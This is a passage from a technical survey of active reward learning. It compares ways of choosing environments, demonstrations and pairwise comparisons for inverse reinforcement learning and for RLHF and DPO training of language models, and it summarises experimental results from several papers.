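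No selection rule can make up for what the list of environments leaves out. For an environment outside the list, the bound includes the added bias described earlier, which grows with that environment's curvature in the directions the list doesn't cover.

The theorem has little bearing on the experiments that accompany it. With the experiments' settings of $\beta = 20$, 100 steps per demonstration, 20 states and 5 actions, the formula for the warm-up requires more than a billion demonstrations, but the experiments used 100 in all. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the budget. The comparison of bounds also doesn't predict that choosing environments will help in these tasks, since the list had 10 environments and could reveal up to 99 directions.

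### When choosing helped

Villin and colleagues varied how much the environments on the list differed. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, every method, including copying, did about equally well. The table covers two other cases, one in which all pairs of environments differed to a similar extent and one in which some environments were much more distinctive than others. The figures are the worst regret across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

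| Where the demonstrations came from | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| One environment, copying | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Villin and colleagues' rule, with warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Villin and colleagues' rule, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |

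With the evenly varied list, variety accounts for 98% of the improvement over a single environment. The selection rule used the environments almost equally often, as taking turns does. With the unevenly varied list, taking turns was hardly better than copying from one environment, and choosing accounts for about 60% of the improvement. Here the rule concentrated on the most isolated environment and on a few that had a lot in common with the rest.

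The active rule saved the most demonstrations on lists of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that taking turns reached with 100. With the warm-up, it needed about 60. The active rule also did better than taking turns on lists of 5 and 20 mazes, so the saving does not require a long list.

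Leaving out the warm-up gave better results in both kinds of experiment. On the unevenly varied lists, a warm-up of a third of the budget raised the final regret by about 15%, and taking turns throughout roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need a separate warm-up because it starts with directions it has not yet covered. They still describe the warm-up as a low-risk safeguard against a poor early estimate. These results suggest that a short warm-up does little harm, but none of the experiments shows a case where it helped.

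They also tried choosing all the environments in advance, which would suit an expert who is available for only one session. This version calculates the curvatures as if every weight were zero. On the random tasks, the best variant did as well as the adaptive rule in new environments, with a worst regret of 0.126. In the mazes, it did worse than taking turns. Which mazes are informative presumably depends on where the goals are, and the learner can infer that only after the expert has moved.

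### Mazes with no way to the goal

The two papers, both co-written by Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis, differ on the value of environments that the expert cannot solve. Kleine Buening and colleagues count unsolvable mazes among the drawbacks of generating mazes at random, because they "yield no information at all". In Villin and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the active rule often selected these mazes.

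How much the learner can infer from such a maze depends on how the expert behaves when it has nothing to gain. Suppose both ends of the corridor are walled off, and the learner does not know that cells 2, 3 and 4 are worth the same. An exactly optimal expert could then do anything. It may stand still in cell 2, which shows that the other two cells are no better, but it would also stand still if they were terrible. An entropy-regularised expert has only one optimal policy here, which is to take every action equally often. If cell 4 were slightly better than the others, the expert would spend more time in it, so seeing it take every action equally often shows that all three cells have the same value. The same reasoning applies to every square the expert can reach in an open maze with the goals sealed off.

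Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated an expert who picks at random among equally good actions, and their inference used the Boltzmann formula. Under these assumptions too, an aimless walk would be some evidence that no goal is nearby. Their statement is strictly true only when the expert has no real choice, for example because obstacles box it in at the start. (In a later test, they kept the area around the start clear.) The jail in Bajgar and colleagues' grid is such a case. By contrast, the actions in the sealed but open maze lead to different squares, and an expert who preferred one square would go there.

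A person might not be informative in such a maze. Someone who knows that there is a goal behind the wall might search for a gap, wait by the nearest wall or give up. A learner that assumes an entropy-regularised expert would interpret any of these behaviours as a preference for certain squares. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated expert followed the learner's model exactly, and some of the fivefold saving may depend on that match. With human experts, it would be safer to leave out unsolvable environments until someone has tested how people behave in them.

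### What it costs to choose

Choosing an environment takes computation because the learner has to predict what would happen in each candidate. By Villin and colleagues' count, the rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues solves on the order of $k$ planning problems per candidate in round $k$. With 100 candidate mazes, that is about 2,000 problems in round 20. Each problem takes almost no time in a small maze, but for a simulated robot each one is a full training run. ED-AIRL took between half a day and a day to run five rounds on one server, with only five randomly drawn candidates per round. Villin and colleagues' rule needs less computation because it reuses policies that the learner has already computed while fitting the reward, but the fitting still requires an optimal policy for every environment in use.

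This is a good trade when an hour of an expert's time costs more than a day of computing. The harder restriction is that the rule with a guarantee has been run only on tasks with at most 49 states, with exact planning and features the learner knew in advance. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features in larger tasks, but they have not tried it. Their guarantee also excludes exactly optimal experts, whereas Amin and colleagues' binary search needs an expert who never makes mistakes, and people are neither exactly optimal nor free of mistakes.

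None of these studies used human experts, whose skill is often limited to surroundings they know. A simulated expert computes a new policy for each maze and is as skilled in the twentieth as in the first. Taxi drivers who know the fastest way across their city would need time to learn a rearranged one, and until then their routes would reflect what they knew about the streets as much as what they wanted from the trip.

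## Comparisons instead of demonstrations

By asking the expert to compare two trajectories, a learner can sometimes get the benefit of a different environment without building it. In the corridor, a demonstration from cell 2 revealed the sign of $x$ only after the learner had put a wall between cells 4 and 5, because an expert who can reach cell 5 usually goes there. With a comparison, the learner can leave out cell 5 by showing one trajectory that steps left into cell 1 and another that stays in cell 2, and asking which is better. An expert who never errs prefers the first exactly when $x$ is positive. If $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the answer gives one bit of information about $x$, the same as a demonstration with the wall in place.

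The expert does not need to know how to act in the situation either. Taxi drivers who have not yet learned a rearranged city's streets could still watch recordings of two trips through it and say which they would rather have taken.

### Information per answer

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. Singling out one reward from a list of a million therefore takes at least 20 comparisons, even if every answer is right and every question splits the remaining candidates in half. A demonstration of 50 steps with four possible actions at each step could in principle carry up to 100 bits. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes the difference to the learner observing every action in a demonstration but only the final choice in a comparison.

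Demonstrations rarely come close to their limit because most steps are predictable from the others. For example, when a perfect expert walks from cell 2, the steps after the first are predictable.

Noise quickly reduces the information a comparison gives. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring cell 1 to staying put is $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, and the expected information gain is one bit minus the average entropy of the answer. This gain falls from 0.76 bits for $\beta = 10$ to 0.19 bits for $\beta = 2$ and 0.06 bits for $\beta = 1$. The judge is least reliable when $x$ is close to 0. With $\beta = 10$ and $x = 0.05$, the answer gives the correct sign of $x$ only 62% of the time.

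A noisy comparison can give more information than a noisy demonstration. With $\beta = 2$, the expert's first step from cell 2 gave about 0.08 bits, less than half of what the comparison gives. The comparison gives more because it removes the attraction of cell 5, which obscured the expert's opinion of cell 1 in the demonstration.

### Effort and control

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes tasks that people find hard to demonstrate, such as moving a robot arm with many joints or driving an aggressive manoeuvre. People may also demonstrate behaviour that they don't want from the robot. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A reward learned from their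 demonstrations alone would favour driving that is more aggressive than they want, however many demonstrations were collected.

Comparisons take time too. Watching two 30-second recordings takes a minute, and the answer provides at most one bit of information. If the same person can drive competently, a one-minute demonstration may well be a better use of their time.

Comparisons also give the learner more control over the data. In a demonstration, the learner may choose the start or the environment, but the expert decides what happens next. In a comparison, the learner chooses everything the person sees, including behaviour that no competent expert would produce, such as a walk into a dangerous cell. However, it can only ask about behaviour it has generated in a simulator or found in recordings. An expert might demonstrate a shortcut that the learner had not found, but could not reveal it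 by choosing between two trajectories that don't use it.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward a learner cannot detect from each kind of data, assuming it has unlimited data and a correct model of the human. They allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state. The table lists their main results for one environment. A fragment is a stretch of a trajectory that can start and stop at any point.

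| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert who uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from the starting states | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
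| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to steps that cannot happen in this environment |

Fragments detect so much because potential shaping changes the return of a fragment $\zeta$ of $n$ steps, from $s_0$ to $s_n$, in a way that depends on where the fragment stops:

$$G'(\zeta) = G(\zeta) + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Potential-based shaping cannot change the ranking of complete trajectories that start in the same state, but it can change that of fragments, because the extra terms do not cancel when the fragments begin or end in different states.

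In the task with two rooms and two buttons, demonstrations could not distinguish an expert who gets 1 for every step that begins in room 1 from one who gets 0.9 for pressing the buttons that lead there. The learner can instead ask whether one press of "switch" is better in room 1 or in room 2. With $\beta = 1$, the expert who likes room 1 picks the press in room 1 73% of the time, and the expert who likes the buttons picks it 29% of the time. By the standard used for the earlier table, about five answers would tell them apart, as many as when the learner could swap the buttons' functions. Comparing complete trajectories that all start in room 1 would not help, because the two experts' returns differ by exactly 1 on every such trajectory.

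This advantage depends on people judging a fragment only by what happens in it. Someone who watches a robot stop just short of its goal may give it credit for being nearly there. If people add the value of the final state to the fragment's return in this way, potential shaping again becomes undetectable in comparisons between fragments that start in the same state.

The second row of the table includes an ambiguity that can make a learned reward fail in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of −10 and 12, so a demonstrator behaves identically under both. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the averages become 1 and −7.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the original demonstrations can have any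 average under the new dynamics. A comparison between the two outcomes would show which pair of rewards is right.

Comparisons in one environment still do not determine the reward for steps that cannot happen there. In the original two rooms, pressing the rewarded button and arriving in room 1 always happen together. A person rewarded for pressing the button and a person rewarded for arriving therefore give the same answers, but they want different things once the buttons swap functions. To tell them apart, the learner needs either an assumption about what the reward depends on or a recording of the rearranged rooms to show the person.

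Most of this makes no difference if the learner will only act in the environment where it collected its data. Skalse and colleagues show that all three kinds of demonstration in the table's first two rows are then enough to compute an optimal policy, as are noisy comparisons. Noiseless comparisons are an exception. In the corridor, every trajectory earns 0, a discounted 1 or a discounted $x$. If $x$ is negative, a perfect judge ranks them in the same order whether $x$ is −0.1 or −100. The learner therefore can't tell from the rankings whether to take a gamble that leads to cell 5 with probability 80% and to cell 1 otherwise, which is worth taking only if $x$ is above −4.

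A noisy judge reveals the size of $x$ through the frequency of mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the judge chooses staying put over cell 1 in 52% of answers if $x = -0.1$ and in 73% if $x = -1$. As with demonstrations, estimating $x$ this way requires the right model of the mistakes and enough mistakes to observe. At $x = -10$, the judge picks cell 1 only about once in 22,000 answers. Asking about the gamble itself is more practical. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles over complete trajectories determine the reward up to its scale and the shaping that complete trajectories never reveal.

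They also prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity if each can detect something the other cannot. They expect more from combining environments, because most kinds of data have similar blind spots within a single environment. These results don't show how many answers a learner needs, which depends partly on which questions it asks.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues developed a method for choosing which continuous motions to compare, such as the paths a car could take among other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights $w$. When a perfect judge compares two trajectories, the answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane, as an optimal expert's choice of action does. The learner looks for the comparison that will remove the largest volume on average, so it tries to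 cut the remaining region in half.

With a noisy judge, an answer reduces the probability of some weights instead of ruling them out. Let $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ be the learner's predicted probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the weights it still considers possible. The expected volume removed is then

$$1 - \bar p_A^2 - \bar p_B^2,$$

which is largest, at one half, when the learner thinks both answers equally likely. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions this method needs. In a simulated driving task, it approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them.

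*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) pointed out a flaw in the formula. If $A$ and $B$ are the same trajectory, each answer has a probability of one half, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the answer is pure chance. Action entropy had the same problem when it kept sending the learner to the jail. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on a more useful question before it found a pair of identical trajectories.

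Nearly identical options cause the same problem. In an example from the same paper, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a question that splits the range in half but that nobody can answer.

### Questions people can answer

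The remedy is to score questions by expected information gain, as Bajgar and colleagues do for demonstrations. This score subtracts the judge's own uncertainty from the learner's uncertainty about the answer, so a question scores well when the learner cannot predict the answer but the judge can give it easily.

In the plate example, suppose the person loses one unit of return for every metre per second between the robot's speed and their favourite, and judges with $\beta = 1$. The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s provides only about 0.007 bits, because even someone who wants a very slow robot picks the slower option only 55% of the time. The choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s provides 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much, but both choices split the range at the same point and volume removal gives both the maximum score.

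Another way to deal with hard questions is to let people answer "about equal". In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, people give this answer 46% of the time when the options are identical, and 10% of the time when their returns differ by 3. Identical options then no longer have the highest volume-removal score, but at 0.64 they are still close to the maximum of 0.67. In simulations on four tasks, each repeated 100 times, the extra answer helped volume removal considerably, but learning was still faster with information gain.

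Bıyık and colleagues also tested the two methods on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in mixed order and without knowing which method produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer information-gain pairs that they could not tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks. At the end of the simulated tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and generally preferred the one from information gain.

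These results favour information gain over volume removal, but the study did not include randomly chosen questions, so it does not show how many answers from real people either method saves compared with asking questions at random. Easy questions may also have a drawback. Bıyık and colleagues mention later work in which such questions could make people think the robot had not understood something it had in fact learned.

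### Starting from a demonstration

A learner with no idea of the reward has to spend its first comparisons on basic facts that a single demonstration would reveal. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore combined the two, and Bıyık and colleagues developed the idea further. Their method, DemPref, starts from the belief

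$$b^0(w) \propto p(w)\,\exp\left(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_i \Phi(\xi_i)\right),$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the demonstrations and $\Phi(\xi_i)$ their feature counts, and then refines it with comparisons. In most of the experiments $\beta_D$ was only 0.02, against 1 for the comparisons, so the learner treated a demonstration as a hint about the general direction of the weights.

In simulation, one demonstration considerably reduced the number of comparisons the learner needed. The table gives the number needed to reach the same accuracy with and without the demonstration.

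| Task | With one demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. Three demonstrations worked even better than one for the spacecraft, and early on for the car, but worse for the robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so extra demonstrations made the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

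DemPref collects all the demonstrations before asking any comparison questions. The learner does not choose the demonstrations, so they provide the same information whenever they arrive, but it can choose better questions after seeing them. Bıyık and colleagues use this reasoning to state a theorem that collecting demonstrations first is never worse. The argument is complete for a single question but slightly weaker for a series, because choosing the best next question each time does not always produce the best series. In their simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but by a small margin. Having the demonstration at all made much more difference than its timing.

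The rule does not determine how many demonstrations to collect. Bıyık and colleagues leave that question open, but on their evidence, one demonstration is a safe choice.

The method does determine when to stop asking for comparisons. Each question has a cost, which may reflect how long it takes or how hard it is to understand, and the learner stops when no question's expected information gain exceeds its cost. If each question has a cost of 0.1 bits, for example, the learner would ask a judge with $\beta = 2$ about the sign of $x$ in the corridor, where the gain is 0.19 bits, but not a judge with $\beta = 1$. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best time to stop, because earlier answers do not, on average, increase the information a given question provides. The proof covers a series of questions fixed in advance. A learner that chooses questions based on earlier answers could in principle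 stop too early, if the answer to a question it didn't ask would have led it to much better ones.

Someone also has to decide how many bits of information justify a given amount of a person's time. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this value on 100 simulated users so that the learner would stop roughly when its accuracy levelled off. With real people, nobody knows the true reward, so nobody can tell when accuracy has levelled off. A team could instead choose a value that keeps the session to an acceptable length, but then the formula has little advantage over a fixed limit on the number of questions.

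### A test against demonstrations alone

Bıyık and colleagues compared DemPref with Bayesian IRL in a study with 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. Participants taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. For Bayesian IRL, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. In simulation, these amounts of data had produced about equally accurate rewards. The robot then trained on each learned reward and performed the task in a slightly different setting.

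Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them would choose that system again. Both differences were statistically significant. Many participants had struggled to control the arm. The robot trained by IRL often did not try to reach the goal, in many cases because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the arm in one of the test settings.

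Since the two methods had done equally well with simulated users, most of the gap probably comes from the quality of the human demonstrations, so the study is weaker evidence about tasks people can demonstrate well. The study also did not provide IRL with demonstrations from several settings. Bıyık and colleagues say that doing so would probably have fixed part of the problem.

Participants did not find DemPref any easier to use. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent about 11 minutes of the session waiting. Choosing questions from a list prepared in advance, as in the later study of information gain, avoids most of this delay.

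A fixed order may not be ideal when people can give more than two kinds of feedback. In Callaghan (2024), the learner requested a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a verdict of good or bad at each step, depending on which it estimated would be most informative. When the learner can choose the situation for a demonstration, the argument for putting demonstrations first no longer applies, because their value then depends on what the learner has already learned.

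### Neural reward models

All of these methods assume a reward with a few weights on known features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues dropped this assumption and trained neural networks on human comparisons of short clips from simulated robots and Atari games. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, they trained several networks and picked the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this selection method a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks.

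Choosing questions requires a realistic estimate of the learner's uncertainty, which is harder to get with a flexible reward model. With only a handful of weights, the learner can draw samples from the posterior. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) takes an intermediate step by using Gaussian processes, which represent uncertainty about a whole function without assuming a fixed formula for it. Even a small neural network has thousands of weights, and a table of how the uncertainties of 5,000 weights are related has 25 million entries.

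Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid most of this by letting the network vary in only 200 directions. They first train it briefly on a few labelled comparisons and record how the weights move. A standard matrix decomposition then picks out the main directions of movement. If $\theta_*$ contains the weights after this training and the columns of $A$ are the directions, every network the learner considers has weights

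$$\theta = \theta_* + A z,$$

where $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The learner keeps a bell-shaped distribution over $z$ and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. It can then draw as many networks as it likes from the distribution and use them to estimate the information gain of each possible question.

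Zhou and Biyik tested this method on 12 simulated control tasks, including running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and a maze. The learner queried a simulated judge 60 times about pairs of 50-step fragments, and the judge's answers included Bradley–Terry noise. They compared the method with four other ways of representing a network's uncertainty, including a group of five separately trained networks like those of Christiano and colleagues. On average across the tasks, the new method predicted unseen answers at least as well as the others. It was also about five times as fast as the group of networks, mainly because it does not retrain on old answers.

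The scoring rule mattered for all five methods. Choosing questions by information gain did at least as well as asking at random for every method. Choosing them by disagreement between the sampled networks, or by the entropy of the predicted answer, did worse than random for at least one method. Part of the reason may be that scoring by entropy again treats the judge's noise as something worth learning about.

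Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour in these experiments. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on recorded data, the active methods all produced similar policies, which did as well as a policy trained on the true reward or slightly worse. The recordings may have limited how much the policies could differ, and 60 answers may have been more than the tasks required. By contrast, Tien and colleagues' robots had policies that failed even though the predictions were accurate. In both cases, accuracy on unseen comparisons was a poor guide to the practical benefit of asking fewer questions.

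Zhou and Biyik also tried the five methods on comparisons labelled by crowd workers, and none of the methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, since their method assumes that all the answers come from one person. A learner based on this assumption may treat two people's disagreement as noise, or fit a reward that neither of them has.

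## Choosing comparisons for training language models

Developers of language models usually learn the reward from comparisons, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has been trained to imitate written examples through supervised fine-tuning. The developers collect prompts, have one or more models write candidate answers, and ask a judge, either a person or another model, which of two answers is better. They then train a reward model, a network that scores each answer, to predict the judge's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

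Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, the policy $\pi$ that strikes the best balance satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x.$$

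The last term cancels when the judge compares two answers $y$ to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

Whichever method they use, developers can choose the prompts, the candidate answers to pair, and the pairs to send to the judge. Most experiments on these choices use a model as the judge, so they show how many labels a choice saves but not how much human time.

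### Comparisons as measurements

Statisticians treat this as a problem of experimental design. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights $\theta$, and let $z$ be the difference between the features of two answers. The judge prefers the first with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z\cdot\theta})$, so each label is a noisy measurement of $z\cdot\theta$. After $n$ labels, the learner's information about the weights is the matrix

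$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top},$$

and its estimate of $z\cdot\theta$ for any pair has a variance of about $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$. This is the same kind of matrix that Villin and colleagues use to choose environments.

Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy with a weight of 1 and brevity with a weight of 0.1. Each pair in the pool differs by one unit in only one feature, and 90% of the pairs differ in accuracy. The judge picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time and the shorter one 52.5% of the time. We count the better answer in each kind of pair as known when the estimated weight is two standard errors from zero. That takes $4/(0.197 \times 1^2) \approx 20$ labels for accuracy and $4/(0.249 \times 0.1^2) \approx 1{,}600$ for brevity.

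A learner that chooses pairs at random needs about 16,000 labels to collect 1,600 about brevity. The other 14,400 are about accuracy, for which 20 would have been enough. Two classical designs correct for this imbalance in the pool. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $H$, and G-optimal design minimises the largest variance $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$ of any pair. Both divide the labels roughly evenly here and need between 3,200 and 3,600. A learner that stops choosing accuracy pairs once it has enough labels to settle that question needs only 1,620.

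The last step saves more when there are more features. With nine features of weight 1 and one of weight 0.1, an even split takes 16,000 labels and the learner that stops early takes 1,800. Zhao and Jun (2026) prove the general version in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. If $d-1$ weights are 1 and the last is a small number $\epsilon$, a G-optimal method needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels and their method needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

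### A guarantee that depends on the pool

Zhao and Jun's target is to get the direction of preference right for every pair in the pool. They measure the difficulty of a pool by

$$\rho^* = \min_{w}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{z^{\top}H(w)^{-1}z}{(z\cdot\theta)^2},$$

where $w$ is the share of labels that goes to each pair and $H(w)$ is the average information per label. The numerator is the G-optimal criterion. The denominator allows the learner to be vague about a pair with a clear winner. In the example with accuracy and brevity, $\rho^*$ is about 406, and the 1,620 labels are four times this, because the learner wanted two standard errors.

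With probability at least $1-\delta$, Zhao and Jun's algorithm gets every pair right after a number of labels whose leading term is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs. If the judge is never more than 95% sure of an answer, $\rho^*$ is at most about 2.6 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning were worst-case, typically an error of order $d/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels. Such a bound is the same whether the pool contains clear winners or near ties, so it cannot show what a learner gains by adapting to the difference.

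The new guarantee also has terms that do not depend on the margins, and these can be far larger than the leading term. For the two-feature example with $\delta = 0.05$, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives about 90,000 labels. In their simulations, Zhao and Jun instead used five warm-up labels per feature.

They also propose a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

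$$D(z) - |z\cdot\hat\theta|,$$

where $D(z)$ is the half-width of the confidence interval for the pair. A pair scores well if the learner is unsure about it and it looks close. Both parts matter. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, a learner that only looked for close pairs spent its labels on 40 hard pairs that were nearly all alike, and it did much worse than random selection. Nor does the rule favour pairs of identical answers, as volume removal did, since for those $z$ is zero and a label adds nothing to $H$. The useful near ties are between answers that differ a lot but are about equally good.

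Zhao and Jun tested this rule on Anthropic's public data set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept a 2-billion-parameter language model fixed and learned only a linear reward on top of it, adding labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule predicted unseen preferences better than random selection and four other active methods. Their rule again did better when they used the rewards to pick the best of eight answers, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

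Ranking every pair correctly may not be worth the labels it requires. In the two-feature example, 99% of the labels go towards learning the judge's very weak preference for brevity, and a policy that got this preference wrong would lose very little reward.

### Pairs with a wide gap

Work on DPO has reached nearly the opposite rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open-weight models from 12 families answer each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks predicted the quality of every answer and estimated the uncertainty in each prediction, and a selection rule picked two answers to label. A large language model then scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions.

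They compared nine rules by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the data each rule produced. The table gives the gain over the starting model for seven of the rules, in percentage points. The first result is an average over four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. They treated differences below 0.8 points on the benchmarks, or below 2 points for the reward model, as noise.

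| Pair selected | Answers to score per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain in reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after scoring all | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A 32-billion and a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

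The two rules that use two scores per prompt to look for a wide gap are new. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either rule gave a better DPO model than training on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of the advantage came from the chat benchmark, where another model judges the answers, but scores improved on all four benchmarks. The reduction in data was smaller for the reward model, which took about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full data set without active selection.

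The last row suggests that the DPO gains have little to do with resolving uncertainty. The rule in that row always pairs the same large and small model and assumes that the large one wins, so it needs no labels, yet it did best with DPO. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that DPO gets a clearer signal from two answers that differ widely in quality than from two strong ones. For the reward model, however, the rule did much worse than random selection, probably because the training answers came from only two models. It also did poorly with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO.

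Melikidze and colleagues generated and scored all 30 answers in advance to compare the rules. The selection therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of answers that must be generated. As a next step, they suggest choosing which models to generate answers with.

### Prompts that divide the answers

A wide gap is only available if the prompt allows one. Nearly every answer to "Are you an AI assistant?" is equally good, while answers to a request for help with hacking range from a refusal to full instructions. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this by the preference variance of a prompt,

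$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{y,\,y'}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy writes independently. If half of the answers are better than the rest by 3 units of reward, the variance is about 0.10. If they are better by only 0.2, it is about 0.001.

They prove that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times $\mathrm{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$, so a prompt with zero variance produces no update. The cube root makes the bound less sensitive to differences in variance. The second prompt's variance is about 80 times lower than the first's, but its bound is only about four times lower. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a prompt with high variance may still produce a small update.

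In practice they estimated the variance from five answers and a reward model already trained on other comparisons. They ranked the prompts in two data sets and trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with DPO on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model compares answers with reference answers, models trained on the top half scored 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than those trained on a random half, after adjusting for length.

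Guo and colleagues got their most striking result on UltraFeedback, a data set of 60,000 prompts with existing labels. They call the labels human, but a language model produced them. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for training on all of them and 24.2% before training. The experiment did not include a random tenth, so it does not show how much of the saving came from choosing the prompts and how much from DPO needing few pairs. The small gaps between the halves suggest that a random tenth might have done nearly as well.

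*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar rule in a commercial chat system built on Llama 3.1. The developers chose prompts whose answers had widely varying reward scores. They had first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average reward, but this selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model gave long conversations lower scores whatever their quality.

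### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new answers throughout training and the judge labels them straight away. The active method picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the policy's own implicit reward. The paper tests it on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with several judges. The table gives win rates against the starting model on the harmlessness task, averaged over three runs.

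| Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork reward model | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork reward model | 61% | 62% |
| Gemma-2B | Skywork reward model | 74% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5 mini | 86% | 79% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85% | 66% |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-5 mini | 69% | 65% |

The active method also took 181 seconds per round, against 9 for random selection.

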